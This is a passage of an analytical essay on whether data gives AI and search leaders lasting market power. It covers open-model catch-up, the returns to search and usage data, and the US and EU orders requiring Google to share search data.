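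Distillation alone can bring a firm closer to the leader but not past it, because a student model that only imitates its teacher can't learn what the teacher can't do. To get ahead, the firm has to add something. It can have the student attempt problems with checkable answers and train it on its successes, which may include problems the teacher failed. It can also use data the teacher's owner lacks, as Cursor did when it trained a borrowed model on reactions from Cursor's users. Cursor got the general ability for free, but its product stood out because of exclusive data, which the critics had said would matter.

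The leaders can also make copying harder. They can limit suspicious accounts, hide a model's intermediate reasoning, or use their strongest model internally for months before selling access to it. Rivals can't distil the model during those months because they can't query it.

### How far the followers trail

The narrowing gap between open and closed models is Abbott's strongest evidence that data does not keep rivals from competing. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that, on some tests, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 8.04 percent in January 2024 and by 1.70 percent in February 2025. Abbott argues that the gap should have held steady or grown if data gave incumbents a decisive advantage.

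In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. At the end of 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the leading American models.

A short, fairly steady lag is consistent with both sides' arguments. It shows that followers can keep up, which is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop that pulls the leader further and further ahead. But followers who learn from the leader's output would lag in the same way for as long as they depended on that output. A shrinking gap in scores is even weaker evidence, because two models that both get nearly everything right on an old test will score about the same even if one is much better at hard problems.

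Customers also haven't moved to open models as much as the small gap might suggest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found closed models have 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to run. Open models may still hold prices down, since customers would have a reason to switch if a closed developer charged too much.

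Their own study examines competition among open models. They analysed weekly download records for 851,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, from June 2020 to August 2025. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Ten equal developers would score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one developer had half the downloads and fifty others had 1 percent each, the score would be 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255. The index therefore rises steeply when one developer has a large share.

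Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Concentration then fell sharply, starting around the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of volunteers adapted. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 percent to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together accounted for 14 percent of recent downloads, and China's share, at 17.1 percent, passed that of the United States.

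Downloads are a rough measure of use, and the figures combine language models with image generators and small tools for sorting text. Still, the pattern gives some reason to doubt that open model development will stay open to newcomers. Many newcomers entered after a technical breakthrough, and then a few well-funded companies led the next wave. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues suspect that the cycle may repeat.

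They also found that openness about data is declining. Models whose training data was disclosed and available accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and about 39 percent by 2025. A newcomer can adapt an open-weight model, but without the training data they can't rebuild it or easily diagnose its faults, and they have to hope that the developer will release the next one.

### When the host changes hands

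Abbott and Marar list Hugging Face among the things that make it easy to switch between models, and Business at OECD describes it as one of the most prominent sites for open models. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company would pay just over $12.93 billion for the site. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, who share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Huang promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia is already its largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

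Hugging Face had been wary of this sort of dependence. According to Fortune (2026), it had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. Nvidia is now paying roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million. Hosting fees alone would not justify that price, so the attraction is presumably the site's position between the people who make models and the people who use them.

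The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. European officials are also looking at the deal. Ten civil society organisations have urged them to investigate, arguing that Europe could escape dependence on a few companies' models only to become dependent on one company's chips (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*).

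It is less clear whether the EU can review the deal. For a merger to qualify, at least two of the companies normally need more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide turnover is below that. Nvidia has challenged an earlier EU review of its purchase of a small company, Run:ai, and the EU's highest court is due to rule on that case in December 2026. If regulators do examine the deal, MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that Huang's promise will be the central issue.

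Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain an advantage. The site could recommend models that run best on Nvidia's chips, or make them the easiest to set up, without removing anything. Nvidia would also get the internal records of who downloads what. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used those records because they are more precise than the public counts. The records would give a chip maker an early sign of which models and rival chips are becoming popular.

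The datasets themselves are fairly safe. Anyone can copy an openly licensed collection to another host, and 8 terabytes fits on a single hard drive. It would be much harder to get 18 million people who are used to looking for it in one place to switch to another.

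## Whether more data keeps making products better

A newcomer can copy open text and learn from a stronger model's answers, but it can't copy the leader's usage data. How much that matters depends on what economists call the *returns to data*, meaning how much each extra record improves the product. A smaller rival can keep up if those returns soon fall to almost nothing. Both sides accept that returns usually diminish, but they disagree about how quickly and about whether the remaining improvement is enough to keep customers.

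The best evidence comes from search engines, which record what people type and which result they click. The share of searches that end in a click on the top result is a rough measure of quality.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses internal Bing logs to study 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of anyone typing between January 2021 and January 2022. It follows each term over the next year to show how Bing's results improved as searches for it came in.

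Comparing early searches with late ones would be misleading, because people who look up a news event in its first hour may be more eager to click than people who check its date a month later. The team therefore counted only the changes in click rate that came from Bing putting a different link at the top. This method works if extra data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order.

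The relationship they found is almost exactly logarithmic, which means that doubling the data adds about the same amount whatever the starting point. They predict that the click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if Bing had Google's data. That prediction assumes 4.28 times as much data as Bing had, which is slightly more than two doublings, so each doubling adds about 0.6 of a percentage point. If m is the multiple of Bing's existing data, then

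click rate = 23.5 + 0.6 × log₂ m

| Data, as a multiple of Bing's | New data needed for this step | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 23.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 24.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 24.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 25.3% |
| 16 | 8 | 25.9% |

Each step in the table adds 0.6 points but takes twice as much new data as the step before. Defenders of data accumulation can fairly say that each extra record soon adds almost nothing. Critics can reply that logarithmic gains never stop, so a firm with twice its rival's data stays 0.6 points ahead however much data both collect.

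The ratio of 4.28 may be too low. In their simulations of the American desktop market, Allcott and colleagues give Google 89 percent of users and Bing 11, which would put Google's data at about eight times Bing's. By the formula above, a ratio of eight would raise Bing's click rate to 25.3 percent, still a gain of less than two points.

The team calls this analysis more speculative than the rest of its work. It uses data only on new search terms, none with more than about 3,000 searches, and extrapolates the curve to terms with millions. The logs also end in January 2023, just before Bing added a version of ChatGPT.

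Microsoft supplied the logs, and three of the five authors used to work at its research arm. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. Microsoft would benefit if Google had to share its data, so the finding that the data would help Bing only a little runs against Microsoft's interest.

### Whether users respond to better results

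The data feedback loop works only if better search results attract users. To study how people choose a search engine, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop internet users from an online survey panel. A browser extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96 percent searched mostly on Google.

The researchers asked some participants to pick a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2 percent of Google users picked Bing. The researchers offered other participants money to use Bing for two weeks. For $10, 58 percent of Google users switched, and a third of those kept Bing when they had to choose again without payment. Many of them said Bing was better than they had expected.

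Another group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder afterwards. Of the Google users who accepted, 46 percent were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked people in this group why they had stayed, 38 percent said they preferred Bing, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

The extension also made Bing worse for some of the people paid $10 to use it, by reversing the order of its ordinary results. They rated Bing's results lower, but its share of the group fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. The drop could have been chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 9 points. This suggests that people respond weakly or moderately to quality, though a larger response is possible.

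Allcott and colleagues then combined the logs and the experiment in a simulation. If Bing received Google's search data, Google's share would stay at 88.9 percent, and the average user would gain about one cent a year. Google's share would not change even if users responded to quality as strongly as the data allows. By contrast, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if users paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good Bing was.

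The logarithm also allows a rough calculation of how strongly users would have to respond for data alone to tip a market. Suppose two search engines differ only in their data, and one has 51 percent of users. Its click rate would be higher by

0.6 × log₂(51/49) ≈ 0.035 points

For the lead to grow, that tiny difference in click rate would have to win the engine more than 1 percent of all users, or about 29 points of market share per point of click rate. A smaller effect would be enough for a firm that already has 90 percent of users. Its click rate would be 1.9 points higher than its rival's, so it could keep its 40 points of share above an even split if each point of click rate added 21. In the experiment, reversing a whole page of results, which presumably lowers relevance by much more than one point, reduced Bing's share by at most 9 points. On these estimates, data strengthens a lead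 in search but could not have created one by itself.

The sample limits this conclusion. The participants were more educated, had higher incomes, and were more likely to be white than American adults in general. The study also left out phones, where switching may be harder.

### Rare searches

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, studied Cliqz, a much smaller company in Munich that ran a search engine designed to protect its users' privacy. In April 2020 Cliqz agreed to produce results for the same searches twelve times with the same algorithm, using amounts of click data that ranged from all of it to a thousandth of it. With half the data, a link that people had clicked ten times for a given search counted as having five clicks, and with 1 percent it counted as having none.

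The researchers sampled searches from five groups, from the most common to the rarest. Nearly 600 people rated the results for 493 searches on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them. For common searches, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and by then their quality was close to Google's. For rare searches, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare searches than for common ones.

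The supplementary materials to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* report that Cliqz returned an empty page for 3 percent of the sampled searches with its full data, 13 percent with a tenth of the data, and 51 percent with a hundredth. Google and Bing did not return an empty page for any of them.

Rare searches made up 74 percent of the traffic in the Cliqz study, so a small search engine can't neglect them. Much of the difference between the Cliqz and Bing results comes from the companies' different starting scales. Cliqz ranked searches by how often they appeared in one week among people using its browser or browser extension, so a search that appeared once there may have been common on Google. On Bing, about 39 percent of searches were for terms that people had typed fewer than 100 times in a year. As a search engine grows, a smaller share of its searches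 is rare in its own data, and the average benefit of more data falls.

Under the logarithmic formula, a search engine with a hundredth of Google's data would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about 4 points of click rate, compared with 1.3 points for Bing. This extrapolates well beyond the range that Allcott and colleagues tested, but it shows how having less data can be a small handicap for an established rival and a serious one for a newcomer under the same formula.

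Gains from more data also vary by search term, which an average doesn't show. Allcott and colleagues calculate that 1,000 more searches on every term would raise Bing's click rate by 1.55 points, mostly through better results for rare terms. They estimate that a term Bing has seen ten times would gain more than 3 points from the extra searches, while a term it has seen a million times would gain almost nothing.

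The studies disagree about common searches. A logarithmic relationship implies that multiplying the data keeps improving results for these searches, but Cliqz's results for them stopped improving. If Cliqz's pattern holds for larger companies, the average gain to Bing would be even smaller than Allcott and colleagues predict, and nearly all of it would come from rare searches.

Neither set of results shows that data decided who won. Klein and colleagues measured the quality of search results but did not test whether better results would have brought Cliqz more users. They say they can't tell from their experiment whether Cliqz could have matched Google even with more data, since Google also has a larger index of web pages. Two days after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing, but that doesn't establish that a shortage of data was the reason. Jens Prüfer, who co-wrote the study,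 also helped develop the model in which a data advantage tips the market, and had argued for compulsory data sharing before this study.

### Using the leader's data, or your own

A small company can sometimes use the market leader's data indirectly. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a Chinese technology company whose app suggested searches as people typed, mixing its own suggestions with some from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, the company randomly withheld the search engine's suggestions from some of the 2.3 million people in the experiment.

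Those people clicked on suggestions 4.6 percent less often. A 10 percent fall in clicks on suggestions leads to a fall of only 1.85 percent in clicks on the top result, so losing the leader's suggestions would have reduced clicks on the top result by less than 1 percent. People also searched just as often as before, which fits the weak response to quality in the Bing experiment.

The loss was 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks and about 4 percent by the end. Lei and colleagues think the company's own suggestions improved as it collected more clicks on them. Their evidence is that the loss was smaller for searches people had made before. The company had been collecting less data of its own while it relied on the leader.

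This supports the defenders' view that a rival can make up for some missing data by learning from its own customers. But the company already had about 100 million monthly users of its search suggestions, and after 16 weeks it had made up only about half the loss. A start-up with a few thousand users would learn much more slowly. The company had also lost finished suggestions, which reflect the leader's software as well as its records, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the records.

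Counting searches may also understate a large firm's advantage. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) examined Yahoo! search logs from 2010 and found that the search engine learned faster from each search when it had more data on the people searching. Suppose a thousand people search for "jaguar". If the search engine has records showing that some of them often read about cars and others about wildlife, it can learn from their clicks which result suits each group. Without those histories, it learns only which result is most popular overall. Two firms with the same number of searches could therefore learn at different speeds.

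Allcott and colleagues did not include this effect, but it probably doesn't overturn their estimate. They compare their curve with the earlier Yahoo! findings, in which the click rate rose by 3 to 5 points between a search term's first search and its 5,000th. Their curve predicts a rise of 6.1 points over the same range, so it already implies a larger gain from additional searches than the Yahoo! findings do.

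### More text for language models

In a 2020 OpenAI paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues described *scaling laws* for the first stage of training language models. They found that a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase its size, its training text or the computing power used to train it. Their results suggested using most of any extra computing power to make models larger.

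Researchers at Google DeepMind corrected this in 2022. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It did better than their earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but had trained on only 300 billion tokens. Developers had been giving their models too little text. The team summarised its results in a formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. The last term is the loss from having too little text. E is a floor that neither a larger model nor more text can lower.

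In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the published constants did not fit DeepMind's own data well. Their corrected estimate of b was about 0.37 instead of 0.28. With the corrected value, doubling the text removes a little over 22 percent of the loss that comes from too little text, compared with about 18 percent under the original value.

Returns to training text diminish faster than logarithmically, because each doubling removes the same fraction of a shrinking reducible loss and so lowers the loss by less than the previous doubling did. A small fall in loss can still bring a noticeable gain in ability, however, and the scaling formula doesn't measure what that gain is worth to customers.

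The formula also treats every token as equally useful, which later work on filtering and rephrasing text has shown to be wrong. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that evidence is sparse beyond about 15 trillion tokens of public text, and that nobody knows whether returns keep diminishing in the same way beyond that point or whether specialised data follows the same curve. The leading models already exceed the range that outsiders have studied.

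Even a perfect scaling law for public text would not settle the argument about market power, because the critics' case depends mostly on data that rivals can't get, especially usage data.

### What usage data adds to chatbots and coding tools

Chat logs contain feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages from more than a million ChatGPT conversations. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83 percent of the messages asked ChatGPT to try again and explained or implied what was wrong.

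Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from the feedback in users' messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers it useful for understanding users but noisy as training material. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things another model would miss. If so, a rival can't fully replace user feedback by having a strong model grade answers.

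Some evidence suggests that real conversations help. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes training a small model on tasks in which a simulated user gives clarifications and feedback. Training worked better with simulated users based on real conversation histories than with one fixed description of how users behave. A rival might need only a modest sample of conversations to build such simulations, but the comparison does not show how large the sample has to be.

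Coding tools provide the most detailed public tests, because a programmer's decision to keep or delete a suggestion is easy to record. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that the suggestions a programmer has accepted help predict which ones they will accept next. This is within-user learning, so it mainly helps a tool keep its existing customers.

Jackson and colleagues trained Cursor's coding agent on its users' reactions. They report that the training signal is noisy and that they need large batches of data to see progress. This suggests that the method stops working below some minimum number of users, though they don't say what that number is.

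Cursor's account of training Tab, its model for suggesting edits, gives some idea of how much data each round of training uses. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so it receives at most about 33 million in that time. A competitor with a hundredth of the traffic would need more than eight days to receive as many. It might manage with fewer, but outsiders can't tell because Cursor has not published results for smaller amounts.

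*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) compared the standard version of Google's Gemini with one adapted to a company's software work. Over seven working days, programmers used the adapted version more and kept more of its code. A comparison of two whole models can't show how much twice the data would have improved the result.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, shows that other changes can matter more than a better model. Programmers dismissed 10 percent fewer suggestions after Microsoft replaced two models with one and adjusted the software that displays the suggestions, but the difference could have been chance once the team allowed for the number of tests it had run. In another test, Microsoft kept the same model and stopped showing suggestions that the programmer had already ignored, and dismissals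 fell by 22 percent. The team also used a language model to grade the new model's suggestions during training, even though Copilot has many users.

None of this work trains the same model on a tenth, a half and all of a developer's usage data and compares the results, and no such comparison appears to be public for any leading chatbot or coding tool. The curves from search can't fill the gap, because search engines learn mostly one search term at a time. In the Bing logs, even a closely related search was worth only about 40 percent as much as a search for the same term, and few terms had such a closely related search. A language model can apply what it learns from one request to many others with different wording, so common tasks may need less data than common searches do, but rare and specialised tasks may still behave like Cliqz's rare searches.

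A developer could test whether more usage data keeps improving its product much as Cliqz did, by holding its training method fixed and varying the share of usage data it includes. The leading developers have the records and computing power to do this, and may already have done so privately. A competition authority that can demand internal documents could request any results.

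## Whether ordering companies to share data answers the objections

A regulator can order a market leader to share some of its data if it thinks the data would help rivals. In *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025), Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, argues that such orders should be far more common. About 20 years ago, Google trained its spellchecker on the typing mistakes of billions of users, data no competitor could match, and AI strengthens the same feedback loop. Surveys suggest that companies never use at least 80 percent of the data they collect. If several firms could work on the same data, they would have to compete on what they did with it, and a small firm would not have to negotiate a licence first.

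Mayer-Schoenberger thinks the alternatives to mandatory data sharing fail. Breaking up a platform leaves in place the process that rewards whoever has the most data. Giving individuals control over their data does little because few people act, even though many care. Ownership rights in data would require more licences, which burden start-ups most.

One precedent is a 1950s settlement that made AT&T license its transistor patents to US firms for free. Start-ups used the patents to design integrated circuits, which helped Silicon Valley get started. But the transistor had already been invented, while a search company must keep spending to produce new records, so having to share them could reduce its incentive to invest. Mayer-Schoenberger also recommends sharing mandates mainly for nonpersonal data, whereas search logs come from people. The two orders now in force against Google include detailed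 rules for making the logs safe to share.

### What Google must share in the United States

In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share data with "qualified competitors", a year after finding that the company had illegally maintained its search monopoly. He also banned exclusive distribution contracts, but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default.

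Mehta ordered Google to share search data because he considered it one of the "fruits" of the antitrust violation, which courts can take away. The illegal contracts covered about half of US searches, so they gave Google records that its rivals could not collect. In a one-week sample of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Bing, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Google argued that Mehta should first calculate how much of the data came from the contracts, but he found no precedent that required this.

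AI companies can qualify. According to Constellation Research's *US v. Google ruling*, the definition covers firms that provide search, search advertising or generative AI, or might start to. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, a firm must also meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. A chatbot developer with no such plans would therefore not qualify.

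Google has to share two kinds of data:

- **Index data.** Google's search index is its database of web pages. Rivals get each page's address, the dates when Google first saw it and last crawled it, its spam score and a few other labels. They don't get the pages themselves, so they still have to crawl the web. Each rival receives this once.
- **User data.** Rivals get the records behind two internal systems. One, called Glue, logs searches along with what people clicked or hovered over. The other, RankEmbed, is a ranking model trained partly on search logs. Google must provide these records at least twice.

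Google keeps its algorithms, its ranking signals and its advertising data. It also keeps the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things, because the data in it does not come directly from users' searches.

Rivals pay only what it costs Google to supply the data. But Mehta required Google to offer *syndication*, in which one search engine supplies finished results to another, on ordinary commercial terms for five years. In the first year, a rival can use syndication for no more than 40 percent of its searches, and the limit falls each year after that. The whole judgment lasts six years.

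The argument for the higher price came from Brave, a small company that runs its own search engine. It warned that syndication at cost would attract firms that put a new name on Google's results and build nothing of their own. Syndication at cost would also undercut Brave, which sells its own results to other companies. This qualifies the case for mandatory access, because a rival that can buy finished results cheaply may have no reason to build a search engine, while one that buys raw data still has to build one.

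Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, said repeated sharing would weaken the company's incentive to innovate because it could not keep all the returns. Tasneem Chipty, testifying for the government, expected better rivals to push Google to improve. Mehta took Murphy's concern seriously enough to limit how much Google shares and how often, but he thought competition in AI would force Google to keep investing.

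### Generative AI in the American case

No witness at the first trial, on liability, described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 remedies hearing, chatbots were the government's main subject, starting with its first witness. Mehta included AI companies because tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to get from search, and because he did not want Google's dominance to carry over to chatbots. Chatbots also rely on search indexes to retrieve information.

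The same rise of AI led him to reject tougher remedies. He let Google keep paying for default placement partly because AI companies now had the money and technology to compete for those deals. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

Mehta also refused to make Google share the data it uses to train its Gemini models. There was little evidence that Google had trained Gemini on search interactions. Google had considered using clicks and queries in pre-training and decided that the benefit did not justify the cost, though its search team did adapt Gemini models for search. The Gemini app also had no clear advantage over other chatbots in accuracy. This is good evidence, tested in court, that the world's largest store of search data had not given Google a general lead in AI by early 2025.

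Google appealed in January 2026. Google vice president Mulholland (2026) argues in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to and that the sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk. In its appeal, Google also objects to giving data to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT did not exist in the period the case covered and has succeeded without the data, according to heise online's *Google fights monopoly ruling*. The government and the states want the appeals court to also stop Google from paying to be the default. The states argue that Google will otherwise use the profits from its past violation to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

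In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the sharing during the appeal, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to concrete harm, MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports. He left Google free to ask again. Later in the year, Google told him that the government's demands went beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides asked the appeals court to prioritize the case so that it could hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

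### Why Google's European dataset had one customer

The European order does not depend on a finding that Google broke the law, because the EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls *gatekeepers*. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data.

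Google began selling such a dataset in March 2024. According to PPC Land's account of the European Commission's full reasoning, only one company had taken a licence, and it had acquired only a small sample. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct searches, but only 30 to 40 percent of all searches by volume, because people often repeat common searches. A buyer therefore got the common searches, which even a small search engine handles well, and almost none of the rare ones, on which Cliqz, for example, had been much worse than Google.

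On 16 July 2026 the Commission set out how Google must comply.

| | Google's dataset from 2024 | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches included | Same wording from at least 30 users | Only common terms, and not unusually long |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, otherwise as fresh as technically feasible |
| Clicks | Number of clicks | Also their order and approximate duration, scrolling and hovering |
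| Price | €1.6 million to €9.9 million for a full quarter | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years for each recipient |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they search the web |

The new method checks whether each part of a search is common, rather than the whole search. If only one person had ever typed "knee pain cycling uphill cheap saddle", Google's old rule would drop the search, but the new one can keep it because each word is common. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes the main steps. Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times. It drops searches that contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords or street addresses. It then makes details such as location less precise, or drops the search, until every user shares a location, device type and language with at least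 999 others. For 95 percent of users, the group will have at least 29,000 people.

Recipients also have to sign contracts. They must keep the data apart from their other records, and may not pass it on or try to work out who made a search. An independent auditor checks them before they get the data, again within six months, and then every year.

To qualify, a company must have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. Either way, it needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It can use the data only to improve its search service. The Commission forbids using the data to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers, or systematically copy Google's results.

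Google has until November 2026 to finish the dataset and until January 2027 to set the price, and must start sharing the data that month, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### Google's objections in Europe

Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot with web search has a component that crawls, indexes and ranks pages like any search engine. Google also said that rivals could use detailed data to imitate its algorithms, which would amount to taking its property. The Commission replied that Article 6(11) names the kinds of data Google must share, and that Google does not have to reveal its algorithms.

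The main dispute is over anonymity. Google holds that before it shares the data, identifying anyone from it must be practically impossible, and that a contract can't make up for data that is still identifiable. The recipients are search engines whose own logs cover many of the same people, and Google doubts that anyone could reliably catch a recipient that matched those logs with the shared data. In April 2026, Google told Politico that its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches to named users under the proposed rules.

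The Commission tightened those rules before adopting them. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary, notes that the minimum group size rose from 50 users to 1,000 and that exact times were removed from the data. Recipients may see at most three related searches in a row. Longer sequences are risky, as AOL found in 2006 when journalists identified people from supposedly anonymous search logs it had published. The commentary still expresses doubt that the method meets the standard of EU privacy law, because a search made up entirely of common words can be unique. This is hard to fix because the unusual combinations that could identify someone are also what a small search engine lacks.

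The Commission and Google also disagree about who has to be anonymous. The Commission reads Article 6(11) as protecting the people who search, not the people they search for. On that reading, if someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Mbappé's name can stay in the data, and ordinary privacy law governs what a recipient does with it.

Google had asked for more time to develop and test a different method, and the Commission refused because the Act allows only six months. The Commission also reported that Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation. At least 30 of them took part or contacted the Commission, mostly with views like Google's, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every submission on its merits. Google's privacy warning could be right whatever the company's motives,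 and the Commission can reopen the decision if independent testing shows that the protections fail.

Google appealed on 29 September 2026. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said that sharing such personal searches without adequate safeguards would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also asked the EU court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

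Even if the order survives, Google has little reason to carry it out well. A patent owner who must license on fair terms at least wants customers, but according to Wolters Kluwer, Google will earn almost nothing from this data and will face stronger competitors if the data is useful. Wolters Kluwer expects Google to delay, and notes that rivals have no right to interim access while the parties argue about price.

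### What rivals would gain

Prüfer and Schottmüller's model gives a rough idea of how much useful data has to survive anonymisation. In the model, a firm's penalty for missing data shrinks as its share of users grows. Suppose a leader with 90 percent of users has to share its data with a rival that has 10 percent, and a fraction s of the data is still useful after anonymisation. The rival then has the equivalent of 0.1 + 0.9s of the market's data. Its penalty is as low as the leader's when

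0.1 + 0.9s = 0.9

which makes s about 0.89. A rival with 40 percent of users facing a leader with 60 would need only a third of the leader's data to be useful. The bigger the leader's advantage, the less room the privacy rules have to remove data without defeating the purpose.

The calculation gives every record equal value. Because returns to data diminish, a rival could probably match Google's quality with less than 89 percent if the shared data included the rare searches, which Google's old dataset left out.

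Rivals also have to win users with the data they receive. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's search data would leave Google's market share unchanged, and the American order still lets Google pay for default placement. The data should help a much smaller search engine more than it helps Bing, and Mehta expected small rivals to improve fastest. But the European threshold of 50,000 users excludes the newest rivals, as well as start-ups with good technology and little money. The Commission suggests that larger recipients might sell better results to these firms, which would leave them dependent on another company's search engine.

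Mehta and the Commission disagree about whether search data gives Google an advantage in chatbots. Mehta found that Gemini had no distinct lead in accuracy. PPC Land reports that the Commission considers Google's chatbots better at finding and retrieving web content than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbots, because of Google's search data. Both findings could be true if search data helps a chatbot find pages without making it better overall. They also come from different years, and Gemini's audience grew quickly in between.

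Neither order covers the records that chatbots produce. Google has to give search data to OpenAI if OpenAI qualifies, but OpenAI does not have to share its conversations with anyone. The Commission has concluded that Gemini is a way of reaching Google Search, but has postponed deciding how Google should share Gemini's data. If the data feedback loop in chatbots turns out to be strong, these orders could help the firm that benefits from it most. The European price rules partly account for this by letting Google charge an extra margin to a recipient whose search service is as large as a gatekeeper's.

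### What sharing does for the other objections

These orders do very little to address concerns about capability advantage. The Commission bans training general-purpose models on the shared data, which is the use that would spread capability most directly. In the United States, rivals cannot train language models on syndicated results, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The Commission's ban probably does rivals little harm, since Google decided that clicks and queries were not worth using to pre-train Gemini. Neither order covers the data that seems to matter more for advanced abilities, such as expert-written tasks and records of agents at work.

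The orders spread knowledge of what people search for from one company to several, all of which must keep it confidential. A newspaper still could not use the data to check whether Google demotes a political party's website, and a health researcher could not use it to track symptoms. The auditors inspect the recipients, not Google's use of the data. Someone worried about epistemic leverage may think it no better for half a dozen companies to know what Europeans search for than for one company to know it.

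The Commission's experience shows how strong that position is. In March 2025 it asked Google for a week of Irish search data to test the anonymisation. It got access in July, found inconsistencies, and in September received a corrected version whose statistics contained further inconsistencies. A regulator with legal powers needed six months to get a usable sample from one small country, so outsiders can hardly expect to check such records on their own.

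Sharing may make the problem of consent worse. Neither order requires Google to ask the people whose searches it shares. Google has complained about this, although it does not ask them before each of its own uses either. Anonymity protects people from exposure, but someone who chose one search engine may still object to helping improve five others. Website owners get nothing from the American order. The government had asked Mehta to give publishers more say over how Google uses their content, and he refused because the request was unrelated to the illegal contracts.

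Viljoen's case for democratic control over data offers a defence of ordering companies to share it. The EU's elected parliament and member governments passed the Digital Markets Act, deciding that the benefits of competition justify sharing everyone's searches. But the law gives the people whose searches are shared no say over which search engines may take part or what those firms do with the improved product. Collective bargaining would let them negotiate these terms.

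### Keeping one product's data out of another

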